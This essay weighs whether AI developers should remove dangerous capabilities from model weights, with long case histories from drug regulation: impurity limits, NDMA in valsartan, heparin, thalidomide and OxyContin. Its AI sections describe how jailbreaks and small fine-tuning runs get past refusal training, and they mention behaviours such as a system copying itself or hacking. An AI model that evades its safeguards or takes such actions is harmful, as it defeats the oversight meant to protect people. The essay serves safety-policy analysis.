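# Product-safety norms from pharmaceuticals and aviation, and whether they transfer to AI models

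## The claim that dangerous capabilities should be absent from AI models

Some researchers argue that an AI model should have no capability that could cause a catastrophe, much as a medicine should contain no poisons and an aircraft should have no faults that would bring it down. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have abilities that would help a person make a weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Developers mostly leave those abilities in place, train the model to decline requests for them, and put filters around it. The researchers object to this practice because they think a responsible manufacturer would release only models without those abilities.

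Whether dangerous capabilities should be absent from AI models depends heavily on how a model acquires an ability and what removing one would mean.

### How a language model acquires its capabilities

Strictly speaking, an AI model is a trained network, made up of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The Centre for Future Generations explains in *Beyond the binary* that the weights capture what the model has learned. A chatbot combines a model with the filters, monitoring and rules about who may hold an account that the company running it adds.

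Pretraining, the first stage of training, starts with random weights and an enormous collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, −log p(next token | tokens before it), which is close to zero if the network gave the actual next token a probability near 1 and large if it gave it a probability near 0. The algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

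A language model learning to predict text acquires skills that improve its predictions, without developers specifying those skills. It predicts the next line of a laboratory protocol better if its weights encode some microbiology, and the next line of a program better if they encode some programming. The training text includes virology papers and code that exploits security holes, and training penalizes prediction errors on these as it does on any other text. Models therefore acquire hazardous abilities in the same way as useful ones, often from the same documents. Later training can add more hazardous abilities. For example, developers now reward models for solving programming tasks that software can check automatically, and a model that becomes good at finding faults in code can also find them for an attacker.

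In this debate, a capability is something a model can do when someone prompts it thoroughly or adapts it, whether or not it normally does so. A dangerous capability is one that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm.

### Suppressing a capability and lacking it

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. In refusal training, one use of fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with polite refusals and train until the refusal becomes the likely continuation, or they have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the well-rated ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF). Both methods change how probable certain outputs are, given certain inputs, without deleting anything in particular.

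In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, collected evidence that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying knowledge mostly intact. Casper compared fine-tuning to putting a thin wrapper around mechanisms that pretraining had already built. A model that declines to give bomb-making instructions may still give them if the request takes an unusual enough form, known as a jailbreak. Casper cites a team that used a jailbreak to get bomb instructions from GPT-4.

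Two other methods target the capability itself. With data filtering, developers remove hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. With unlearning, they alter a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, also separates measures that limit what a model can do from measures that shape how it responds. It warns that people can get around filtering and unlearning by reintroducing dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

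The terminology is not settled. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) applies the term "capability control" at three levels: the training data, the learning process, and the deployed system with its input and output filters. Under this usage, a developer could control a capability while leaving it intact in the weights. The claim that dangerous capabilities should be absent is narrower because it concerns only the weights.

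The difference between removing a dangerous capability and suppressing it matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify them. A person running such a model at home has no company filter to get past and can fine-tune the refusals away. In one study Casper lists, as few as ten training examples undid a model's safety training.

Taken literally, the definition above makes it impossible for a model to lack a capability, since "adapting" a model without limit includes teaching it the subject from scratch. Absence therefore has to be defined relative to effort. On a reasonable reading, a model lacks a capability if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

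Researchers can test for something close to absence. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that uses a set of facts an unlearning procedure should have removed, chosen so that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another. Researchers fine-tune the model on some of these facts and check whether its accuracy on the rest goes up. If it does, the information was still in the weights and the model had only stopped producing it.

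Casper's own standard is stricter. His running example is a model without knowledge useful for bioterrorism. He would want it to pass a high-school Advanced Placement biology exam but fail a test on making pathogens, whatever the language of the test, even when jailbroken or fine-tuned on a small amount of relevant data. Ideally, it would also be no help to someone who pasted the relevant papers into the prompt. This last condition is the hardest to meet. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on data filtering, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

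### The argument in premises

With those terms in hand, the argument is short.

1. Responsible industries do not sell products that contain the means of a catastrophe.
2. Some AI models contain such means.
3. The guards that developers put around those means fail.
4. So developers should remove the means from the models.

People sometimes summarize this claim by saying that a product should not contain "the seeds of catastrophe". The phrase has no established author, and it makes it harder to see where the argument could be wrong.

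Premise 1 is false if taken literally. Airliners take off full of kerosene, and many useful medicines kill in overdose. A defensible version would be that responsible industries sell hazardous products only after removing the hazards they reasonably can and showing that the rest are under control. This version is much weaker, and it turns the argument into a dispute about what developers can reasonably remove.

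The usual examples for premise 2 come from biology and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in models, described coding assistants that might let novices carry out cyberattacks and biology assistants that might troubleshoot the sticking points in developing a weapon. These were mostly forecasts in 2024, but models have become far more able since, which makes the premise easier to defend. The word "contain" may still mislead. Unlike a vial of nerve agent, which endangers whoever drops it, weights that encode how to make nerve agent are dangerous through someone who asks, understands the answer, and has a laboratory, or through the tools a developer has connected to a model that acts on its own.

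Premise 3 is well supported if it means that guards sometimes fail. But to justify removing a capability, guards must fail often enough, and with bad enough results, to outweigh the drawbacks of removal. This stronger claim is easy to accept for an open-weight model, since the user controls every guard. It is contested for a model that a company offers as a service, and some critics hold that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be judged from the model alone.

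The list also leaves out the assumptions that developers can remove the dangerous capabilities and that the resulting models would still be worth having. A drug company would not be irresponsible for leaving some impurities in a medicine if removing them would destroy the active ingredient.

### Russell: making safe AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, is the best-known defender of the comparison with other industries. Fortune (2023) reported that he asked an audience whether they would board a plane that no one had ever tested, and said that sandwiches are more heavily regulated than AI systems. In a statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Russell said that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they can release it.

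This claim draws on a distinction between making AI safe and making safe AI. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) called making AI safe a conceptual trap. It assumes that AI systems simply arrive and that the safety community must then make them safe. He compared this to an alien spaceship landing and someone being given the job of making its contents harmless. He wants developers to build systems from components they understand, combined in ways they can analyse, as engineers do with a nuclear plant or an aeroplane.

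Russell argues in his article "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", which a blogger reprinted with running objections as *Red Lines* (2025), that developers do not understand how a language model generates its behaviour. RLHF makes unacceptable answers less frequent, but it gives no one grounds to say with high confidence that they will not occur. Russell considers "safe" too vague a word to regulate with, so he would have regulators draw red lines around specific behaviours that anyone would find unacceptable, and require developers to show in advance that their systems will not cross them. His examples, from a talk on the same theme, were a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

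A red line of this kind prohibits a behaviour, not a capability. A system with extensive knowledge of pathogens would satisfy Russell if its maker could show that it would never pass that knowledge to a terrorist. A developer who removed all virology from a present-day language model would have dealt with one red line but left the system as opaque as before. Russell's position supports premises 1 and 3, but his remedy is to build systems differently. People who cite him in favour of removing capabilities are adding a step of their own.

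In the talk, Russell said that safe construction would make testing unnecessary. The article's examples set a looser standard. Nuclear operators calculate that the expected time before core damage exceeds a required minimum, and a regulator can challenge an assumption in the calculation, such as that two tubes from the same factory will fail independently. Evidence for a medicine comes with statistical error bounds and relies on assumptions, such as that results in adults hold for children. Neither is a mathematical proof, and the evidence for medicines comes from testing. *Embedding safety in ML development*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, makes the same point more generally, arguing that most fields of safety, including the operation of aircraft and nuclear plants, do not solve the problem with guarantees. The industries Russell invokes support his demand that developers carry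 the burden of proof, but they give much less support to the idea that developers must provide a mathematical proof.

The blogger who reprinted the article objects more bluntly that aviation did not start with safety. The Wright brothers and their successors first worked out how to make an aircraft fly, and safety came later, after many pilots had died. This is fair as history. But learning from accidents is a tolerable policy while the accidents stay small, and no early crash could have killed millions of people. Most of the people who died in early aeroplanes had also chosen to get into them.

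### Casper: models that know only what they need

Casper's proposal is closer to the claim as the premise states it, and it doesn't draw on pharmaceuticals or aviation. He argues that a system for high-stakes use should have only the capabilities its application requires, because jailbreaks and fine-tuning keep bringing back abilities that developers thought they had dealt with. He calls this scoping, and denies that it is an argument for narrow AI, since a system may need many capabilities. He gives the example of an image generator, which can be useful for many purposes without being able to produce fake pornography of real people.

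Developers could scope a model in two ways. In *passive* scoping, they list what the model should be able to do and aim to leave it incapable of everything else, as with a software whitelist. They might train it only on carefully chosen text, or distill a large model into a smaller one that keeps only the target skills. In *active* scoping, they list what the model should not be able to do and remove those capabilities, as with a blacklist, for example by editing the model's weights to erase its knowledge of one subject.

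A whitelist is preferable where it is practical, because a blacklist protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Casper gives this as one of his main motives. Nobody will anticipate every failure before release, and a model with no abilities outside its job has fewer ways to fail unexpectedly. But a whitelist makes a model less general. Most commercial language models sell because customers use them for things the developer never listed, and it is not obvious what a whitelist for such a product would include.

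Casper calls selecting the training data a powerful and underrated method, but he names two problems with it. A model can probably learn to do harm from text that looks harmless, because many abilities are dual-use. A model trained on strictly selected text may also not be capable enough for the work people want from it, a drawback that AI researchers call a safety tax. On the first problem, a commenter on the post added that a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks, or to advise on acquiring biological weapons, from ordinary computer science and biology textbooks, in which case there would be no harmful document to remove.

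Other readers objected that a model that knows nothing about manipulation or weapons might not notice when a user is manipulating it or building a weapon. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, answered part of this by separating information from skill. He suggested keeping some facts, such as the blueprint for a nuclear bomb, out of the weights and supplying them to authorised users from a separate store. An understanding of deceit is harder to separate in this way, since a system needs it to spot a liar as much as to lie. Casper's list of things to remove distinguishes *facts*, *tendencies* such as dishonesty, and *skills* such as writing certain kinds of code, and he says he knew of little work on editing skills.

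### The principle from chemical engineering

The preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it is much older than language models. Its best-known statement comes from Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and safety adviser at the chemical company ICI. In June 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, in the north of England, killed 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Each pass through the reactors converted only about 6 per cent of it, so the operators kept a very large stock of hot liquid circulating to make a modest amount of product. A temporary pipe gave way, tens of tonnes escaped, and the resulting vapour cloud ignited.

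Kletz asked why there had been so much cyclohexane, when the natural response was to ask for better pipes and stricter supervision. In a 1977 lecture, published as *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, he argued that designers should try to avoid hazards before they try to control them. They can keep less of a dangerous material on site, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that there are fewer ways to make a mistake. This approach became known as inherently safer design. The Bhopal disaster of 1984 illustrated the need for it. The methyl isocyanate that escaped there and killed thousands of people was an intermediate, neither the plant's raw material nor its product. The operators found it convenient to store in bulk but did not strictly need to.

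Occupational safety has a similar idea in the hierarchy of controls. In the version that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health teaches, the best measure is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is to substitute something less dangerous. Below these come engineering controls such as machine guards, then administrative controls such as training and warning signs, and finally protective equipment for the worker. Unlike the measures at the bottom, those at the top keep working when people are tired, careless or badly trained.

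If the hierarchy of hazard controls were applied to AI, data filtering would count as elimination, an output filter as an engineering control, and a company's terms of use as a warning. Refusal training doesn't fit neatly into any one category. It is built into the product, like an interlock on a machine, but it works only as long as the model keeps behaving as its developers trained it to.

The case for elimination is stronger for a chatbot than for a factory in one respect, because valves fail by accident, whereas people attacking a model look for its weakest guard and can tell everyone else once they find it. The case is weaker in another respect, because the same information is available elsewhere. Nobody on a factory site can be burned by cyclohexane once the factory gets rid of it, but if a developer removes the contents of a virology textbook from a model, the textbook is still in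 the library, and the only gain is withholding whatever the model would have added to it.

Neither Kletz nor the hierarchy requires a product without hazards. Kletz used the word *safer*, which compares one design with another. The hierarchy ranks measures, and engineers start at the top where that is feasible. A factory that makes chlorine cannot eliminate chlorine, so its owners rely on small stocks, strong tanks and alarms, which is accepted as consistent with the principle. AI developers who follow the principle must therefore seriously consider removing a dangerous capability before settling for guards, but the principle doesn't cover what they should do when removing it would mean losing the product.

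### Impurities, structural flaws and inseparable hazards

An analogy between industries supports a rule only if the reason for the rule holds in both. Someone who argues from medicines has to identify a rule that regulators actually apply, explain why it makes sense for medicines, and show that the same reason applies to models. The obvious reason for purifying a drug is that the contaminant does nothing for the patient, and a chemist can measure it and remove it. Whether the same is true of a dangerous capability depends on the capability, and it helps to distinguish three cases.

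Solvent left in a tablet after manufacturing is a separable impurity. The manufacturer can measure and reduce it without making the tablet less effective. The counterpart in a model would be a memorised recipe for a nerve agent, which almost no customer needs and which connects to little else the model does. If all dangerous capabilities are like this, the argument that they should be absent from models is close to sound.

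A crack in a wing is a flaw in the structure, so it can't be filtered out like an unwanted ingredient. It comes from the way the wing was made and the loads it has carried, and engineers deal with it through design, inspection and repair. A model's tendency to deceive and its vulnerability to jailbreaks are flaws of this kind. Russell thinks language models as a whole have the same kind of problem. In his talk, he imagined an aviation industry that had given up on machines and bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator then pointed out that in tests the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the sea, which purifying the birds would not have fixed.

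Morphine relieves pain and can stop a patient's breathing by acting on the same receptors. Manufacturers can't sell one effect without the other, so doctors control the dose and the law restricts who can have it. Dearnaley's example from biology is culturing pathogens, a skill equally useful for making vaccines and weapons. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes this problem as a central limit on unlearning, because in fields such as computer security and biology the same information can help or harm. It adds that a model may combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful, and that removing those pieces could badly damage legitimate uses.

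Whether knowledge belongs in an AI model depends on what the buyer uses the model for. Detailed virology is an impurity in a program that helps children with spelling, but an active ingredient in a model for a vaccine laboratory. A regulator can judge what belongs in a drug because the drug has a stated use. A general-purpose language model has no stated list of uses, and its developer usually sells the same weights to schools and laboratories.

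## How drug makers and regulators handle toxic impurities

Some hazards should simply be left out of a medicine, as a 1937 case in the United States shows. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug sold as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. The company added raspberry flavouring, checked the taste, look and smell, and shipped the result as Elixir Sulfanilamide without finding out whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require safety tests, and inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol, which the product did not contain. Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety the next year.

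The solvent was not strictly an impurity, because the company added it on purpose. But it only carried the drug, and patients could already take sulfanilamide in other ways, so they lost nothing when the solvent was removed. Even this easy rule has to be enforced. In 2022 the World Health Organization warned of cough syrups containing the same solvent, which it linked to the deaths of more than 60 children in the Gambia.

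### Ordinary impurities

Most unwanted substances in medicines are hard to remove completely. Chemists make a typical drug through a chain of reactions, each of which leaves traces of starting materials, catalysts and by-products, and more impurities form as the drug ages. Regulators therefore allow some impurities, but they expect the manufacturer to identify any above a stated level and to keep each one below an amount the regulators consider safe.

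The main standards come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies from several regions agree on technical guidelines. The general one for new active ingredients appears in the United States as FDA's *Q3A Impurities in New Drug Substances* (2008). It defines an impurity as any component of the drug substance other than the drug itself, and sets three thresholds. For a drug that patients take in doses of up to 2 grams a day, the manufacturer must do the following to meet the guideline:

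- report any impurity above 0.05 per cent;
- work out the chemical structure of any impurity above 0.10 per cent, or above 1 milligram a day if that is less;
- "qualify" any impurity above 0.15 per cent, or above 1 milligram a day if that is less, which means producing evidence that it is safe at that level.

In one of the FDA's examples, a patient takes half a gram of a drug a day. If an impurity makes up 0.12 per cent of the drug, the manufacturer has to identify the impurity but needn't study its safety. At 0.16 per cent, the manufacturer has to do both, or purify the drug further. Existing animal studies and clinical trials count as safety evidence if the batches they used contained the impurity at that level. Otherwise the manufacturer may need to run new studies, such as tests for genetic damage and a 14- to 90-day toxicity study in one animal species.

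These rules are more permissive than the word "purity" suggests, since a manufacturer can usually sell a drug containing almost 0.1 per cent of a substance that nobody has identified. But the FDA also expects limits to reflect what the manufacturing process can achieve, so a company whose process makes a cleaner drug shouldn't set its limits as high as the safety data alone would justify. This resembles the defensible version of premise 1, that companies should remove the hazards they reasonably can.

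The thresholds also rest on the assumption that most poisons do no harm below a certain dose. The guideline allows lower thresholds for unusually toxic impurities, but substances that damage DNA needed separate rules.

### Impurities that damage DNA

A substance that causes mutations can cause cancer at very low doses. Toxicologists usually assume that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose without ever reaching zero, so regulators have to choose a risk they will accept rather than look for a harmless dose. *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities*, published in Europe by the European Medicines Agency (2023), sets the acceptable risk for a medicine on the market at about one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people who take it throughout their lives. For early clinical trials, when nobody yet knows whether the drug works, the limit is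 one in a million.

For a mutagen with no cancer studies, M7 sets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day, based on the one-in-100,000 risk. Toxicologists derive this limit from animal experiments on known carcinogens. They take the dose that gives half the animals tumours, using the most sensitive species and part of the body, and draw a straight line down from it to the dose that matches the target risk. No clinical trial could detect a risk that small. The EMA document calls the concept "highly hypothetical" and puts the likely increase in cancer well below 1 in 100,000, compared with a lifetime risk of more than 1 in 3 from all causes.

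The default limit applies to drugs that people take for more than ten years. For shorter treatments, the daily allowance rises to 10 micrograms for up to ten years, 20 for up to a year, and 120 for less than a month, because the guideline assumes that cancer risk depends on the total dose.

Manufacturers don't have to test every trace substance in animals. They first search for existing data, then run two kinds of computer program that predict from a molecule's structure whether it will cause mutations, one based on expert rules and the other on statistics. If neither predicts mutations, the manufacturer can treat the substance as an ordinary impurity. If either does, the manufacturer can keep the substance under the limit or test it on bacteria. A negative result from a properly conducted test overrides the prediction.

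M7 offers four ways to show that an impurity stays within its limit. A manufacturer can test the finished drug substance, or test a material earlier in the process. It can also accept more of the impurity early on if it shows that later steps remove the excess. Finally, it can skip testing if the chemistry leaves no realistic way for the impurity to survive. Thionyl chloride, for example, reacts rapidly and completely with water, so a later step that uses plenty of water will destroy it. This last option is closest to what Russell wants from AI developers, which is an argument for safety based on understanding how the product is made. Such an argument depends on the manufacturer knowing the relevant reactions, and valsartan's manufacturer had missed one.

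### The NDMA limit for valsartan

Valsartan is a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. In 2018, some of it turned out to contain N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. NDMA belongs to the nitrosamines, a group so potent that the default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day in the ICH M7 guideline is too high for them. Where good data exist, regulators calculate a separate limit for each nitrosamine.

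The calculation for NDMA appears in FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024). It starts with the daily dose that gave tumours to half the rats in a study, 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The figure for mice was about twice as high, so the FDA used the rats, which gave the more cautious result. Going from a risk of 1 in 2 to a risk of 1 in 100,000 means dividing by 50,000, and the guideline assumes that a patient weighs 50 kilograms:

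acceptable intake = 0.0959 mg/kg × 50 kg ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.000096 mg, or 96 nanograms a day

The highest daily dose of valsartan is 320 milligrams. Spreading 96 nanograms over it gives the permitted concentration:

96 ng ÷ 320 mg = 0.3 ng per mg = 0.3 parts per million

The limit applies to how much NDMA a person swallows, so the permitted concentration depends on the size of the dose. The FDA's table for related drugs allowed 0.96 parts per million in losartan, which has a maximum dose of 100 milligrams a day, and 3 parts per million in candesartan, which has a maximum of 32 milligrams. The general guideline would not have required drug makers to report NDMA at these levels, because its reporting threshold of 0.05 per cent equals 500 parts per million, more than 1,600 times the NDMA limit for valsartan.

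### How NDMA got into valsartan

Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient valsartan for other firms, approved a new manufacturing process in November 2011 to increase yield and lower costs, according to PharmaCompass' *Valsartan may have been contaminated since 2011, says FDA warning letter* (2018). BioPharm International reported that the FDA later found the company had not properly assessed whether the new process could form mutagenic impurities, or whether it needed new tests to detect them.

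The FDA's guidance on nitrosamines explains how such a process can go wrong. Manufacturers often use a reagent called an azide to build a ring of carbon and nitrogen atoms, like the one in valsartan, and may destroy the leftover azide with nitrous acid. Dimethylformamide, a common solvent, can break down into dimethylamine when heated for a long time. The nitrous acid and dimethylamine then react to form NDMA, a carcinogen.

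Routine purity tests are unlikely to detect nitrosamines. On 6 June 2018, a customer complained to Huahai about an unexplained peak in a test for leftover solvents. In a warning letter to the company that November, FDA (2018) wrote that the peak was NDMA, a nitrosamine, and that Huahai had investigated and attributed it to three features of the process acting together, including the choice of solvent.

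Whether Huahai should have foreseen this is disputed. FDA officials at first described the impurity as unexpected, but Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that the agency later faulted the company even if it had followed "current industry practice". Both views have some merit. The FDA's own guidance cites papers on these reactions from 1967 and 1972, so the knowledge was available, but hardly anyone had thought to apply it. Other manufacturers had missed the problem too, and regulators later found nitrosamines in drugs for diabetes, heartburn and tuberculosis.

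### The cost of removing an impurity

In July 2018 the FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated valsartan every day for four years, one of them might eventually get cancer as a result. That was more than ten times the risk the limit allows. A year later the agency said the actual risk was smaller because the vast majority of patients had received much less NDMA than the estimate assumed, as Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls*. However, the 2011 date in the warning letter allows for more than four years of exposure, which would raise the risk. Both the estimate and the limit extrapolate in a straight line from animal data, so neither measures how many patients became ill.

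The FDA treated the contaminated drugs less strictly than a ban on carcinogens would suggest. It said nitrosamines should not be present in medicines, and companies recalled batches that exceeded the limits. But it temporarily allowed levels below those limits to avoid a shortage, and it told patients with recalled tablets to keep taking them until they had a replacement, because untreated high blood pressure can lead to heart attacks and strokes. Healio's *Actual risk from impurities in valsartan, losartan likely lower than published estimates* (2019) quotes Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, as saying that stopping treatment was far riskier than the trace impurities.

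In March 2019 the FDA allowed some losartan manufacturers to sell tablets with up to 9.82 parts per million of a nitrosamine, about ten times the limit it had just set, while they changed their processes. Its scientists had concluded that about six months at the higher level carried roughly the same cancer risk as a lifetime at the lower one. It also let manufacturers keep distributing two contaminated tuberculosis drugs, rifampin and rifapentine, until they could reduce the impurities. The agency was stricter with ranitidine, a heartburn drug sold as Zantac, in which NDMA, another nitrosamine, could build up during storage. In April 2020 it asked companies to take all ranitidine off the US market. Heartburn patients could usually take something else, but there were few good substitutes for the tuberculosis drugs.

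NDMA is also present in food. By the FDA's figures, a pound of bacon contains more than three times the daily limit, and a day's recommended portion of smoked meat could contain ten times the limit. M7 permits higher limits for an impurity when people get much more of it elsewhere, as they do with formaldehyde, which the human body produces. People make a similar argument against restricting AI models when they object that dangerous information is already in the library. Regulators accept the reasoning in principle, but the FDA kept the 96-nanogram limit for NDMA. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a hazard is acceptable in its product just because it also exists elsewhere.

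The affair also led to a longer list of impurities to check for. The FDA noted in 2019 that the ICH revises its guidelines as new impurities and risks emerge. It also noted that companies send it more than 5,000 requests a year to change approved manufacturing processes and other details that affect quality. Some of those changes could introduce an impurity that isn't yet on any list.

### The heparin adulterant

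The heparin contamination of 2007–08, unlike the one at Huahai, probably involved someone deliberately trying to get a contaminant past the tests. Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. US hospitals reported sudden drops in blood pressure and severe allergic-type reactions in patients who had received it, many of them on dialysis. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths, though it couldn't establish in each case that heparin was the cause.

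The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. The suspect heparin did slow clotting, partly because it contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically modified form of a substance from animal cartilage. Guerrini and colleagues (2008), in *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events*, identified it with nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that reveals a molecule's structure. Kishimoto and colleagues (2008) then showed that it activated a chain of enzymes in human blood plasma that can lower blood pressure, and that it lowered blood pressure in pigs. The contaminant does not occur naturally and costs far less than heparin. Investigators suspected that a supplier in China had added it to save money, but they never identified who did it.

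Q3A would have been little help, because it excludes crude animal products and leaves contaminants from outside the manufacturing process to good manufacturing practice rules. A more basic problem was that the existing test measured heparin's intended effect, so a substance that imitated the effect could pass. In 2008, regulators responded by also requiring tests of the molecule's structure. Those tests would detect the same adulterant again, but another supplier who wants to cheat can study them too.

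Removing the adulterant was still the obvious remedy, as it had been with the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, because neither substance was of any use to patients. Thalidomide was different because the drug itself caused the injuries.

### Thalidomide and the idea of a purer drug

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors there and in many other countries also gave it to women with morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies. The manufacturer withdrew it from the German market in November 1961.

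Thalidomide exists in two forms that are mirror images of each other, and the tablets contained equal amounts of both. In 1979 a German team led by Gottfried Blaschke reported that only one form caused malformations in rodents. Many textbooks and lectures have since repeated the conclusion that selling only the other form would have prevented the disaster.

Purifying thalidomide tablets to contain only the supposedly safe form would not have protected the unborn child, because the two forms turn into each other in the body. *Stereospecific determination, chiral inversion in vitro and pharmacokinetics in humans of the enantiomers of thalidomide* (Eriksson et al., 1995) measured the conversion in human blood and in volunteers, and found that it happens within hours. A pregnant woman who took only the supposedly safe form would soon have had both in her blood.

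Later research made thalidomide's hazard look even harder to separate from its benefits. Ito and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of a Primary Target of Thalidomide Teratogenicity*, showed that the drug causes malformations by binding to a protein called cereblon. Other groups then found that thalidomide and its chemical relatives work against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, by binding to the same protein. Binding makes the cell destroy other proteins, and different ones matter in tumours and embryos, so chemists may yet find a drug that separates the two effects. But lenalidomide and pomalidomide, close relatives already on the market, carry the same pregnancy warning.

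### Restricted distribution

Thalidomide returned to use because doctors found it could do things other drugs could not. In the 1960s Jacob Sheskin, a physician in Jerusalem, gave it to leprosy patients who couldn't sleep, and found that it relieved a painful complication of the disease. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998 and for multiple myeloma in 2006.

The approval came with controls on who could obtain the drug. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of contraception and take a pregnancy test before starting treatment and at regular intervals afterwards. Pharmacies could supply at most four weeks of capsules at a time, without automatic refills. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to require such programmes, known as Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies, when a drug's benefits would not otherwise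 outweigh its risks.

Controls like these depend on enforcement. *Thalidomide, a current teratogen in South America* (Castilla and colleagues, 1996) identified 34 children with thalidomide injuries who were born after 1965, in regions where leprosy was common and the drug was still in use. Even a strict programme leaves some risk. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, has had a compulsory US register called iPLEDGE since 2006. Among patients of a large Californian health provider, Shin and colleagues (2011) found about three pregnancies for every 1,000 courses of treatment before the register began and slightly fewer afterwards, a difference so small that it could be due to chance.

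The controls can also keep a useful drug from people who need it. Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other treatments don't, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. For years, US pharmacies could dispense it only through a programme that tracked patients' blood tests. Psychiatrists long complained that the paperwork was keeping patients off the drug. The FDA dropped the requirement in 2025 after concluding that the programme was no longer necessary, though it still recommended the tests.

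### OxyContin's harder tablet

Opioids are a harder problem for access controls because people seeking the hazardous effect often try to get around those controls. OxyContin contains oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, and releases it over about twelve hours. Anyone who crushed the original tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a tablet that resists crushing and turns into a thick gel in water. The new tablet contained the same drug but had a safeguard built in, so it is more like refusal training, or attempts at tamper resistance in open-weight models, than data filtering.

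The abuse-deterrent version of OxyContin reduced abuse of OxyContin itself. In *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012) surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 per cent before the change to 12.8 per cent 21 months later, while heroin use nearly doubled. In interviews with some participants who had experience of both versions, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new tablet's deterrent, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

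Economists have since tried to estimate how many people died as a result. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared US states by how common OxyContin abuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths rose fastest afterwards in the states with the most abuse, and an earlier version of the paper attributed as much as 80 per cent of the national rise to the new tablet. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths started climbing within about a month of the change, and calculated that each prescription opioid death the reformulation prevented was offset by a heroin death.

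These estimates could be too high. States with a lot of OxyContin abuse may have differed in other ways, including how easily people could get heroin, and from about 2013 dealers increasingly mixed heroin with fentanyl, which is far more lethal. Data on hepatitis C, which spreads through shared needles, provide a partial check. In another study, Powell, Alpert and Pacula (2019) found that hepatitis C rose by 222 per cent in states with above-average OxyContin abuse and by 75 per cent in the rest, a gap that fentanyl's potency doesn't readily explain. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but the evidence that many users switched to heroin is strong.

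The OxyContin case shows that a measure can make one product much safer and still save few lives if people can easily get something worse. Withdrawing the drug completely would probably have caused the same problem, since people who were already dependent would still have looked for a substitute, so the case isn't evidence that removing a hazard works better than guarding it.

### Which hazards the industry accepts

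Drug makers remove a hazard when it does nothing for the patient and they can make the drug without it, as with diethylene glycol and the heparin adulterant. They limit hazards that come from the manufacturing process, and set the limit according to the dose, the length of treatment and the harm a shortage would cause. When the hazard comes from the active ingredient itself, they sell the drug if its benefits are large enough, under controls that range from requiring a prescription to registering every patient.

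M7's limits on mutagenic impurities depend partly on what the drug is for. The guideline does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer. Its strict limits also don't apply to impurities in a drug that itself damages DNA at the doses patients take, since a trace of another mutagen would add little to the risk. For other drugs, regulators can accept higher levels case by case if the disease is severe or the patient has few alternatives. An amount of an impurity that could lead to the recall of a blood-pressure tablet may therefore be of little concern in a cancer drug.

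## How aviation handles structural flaws and unintended software functions

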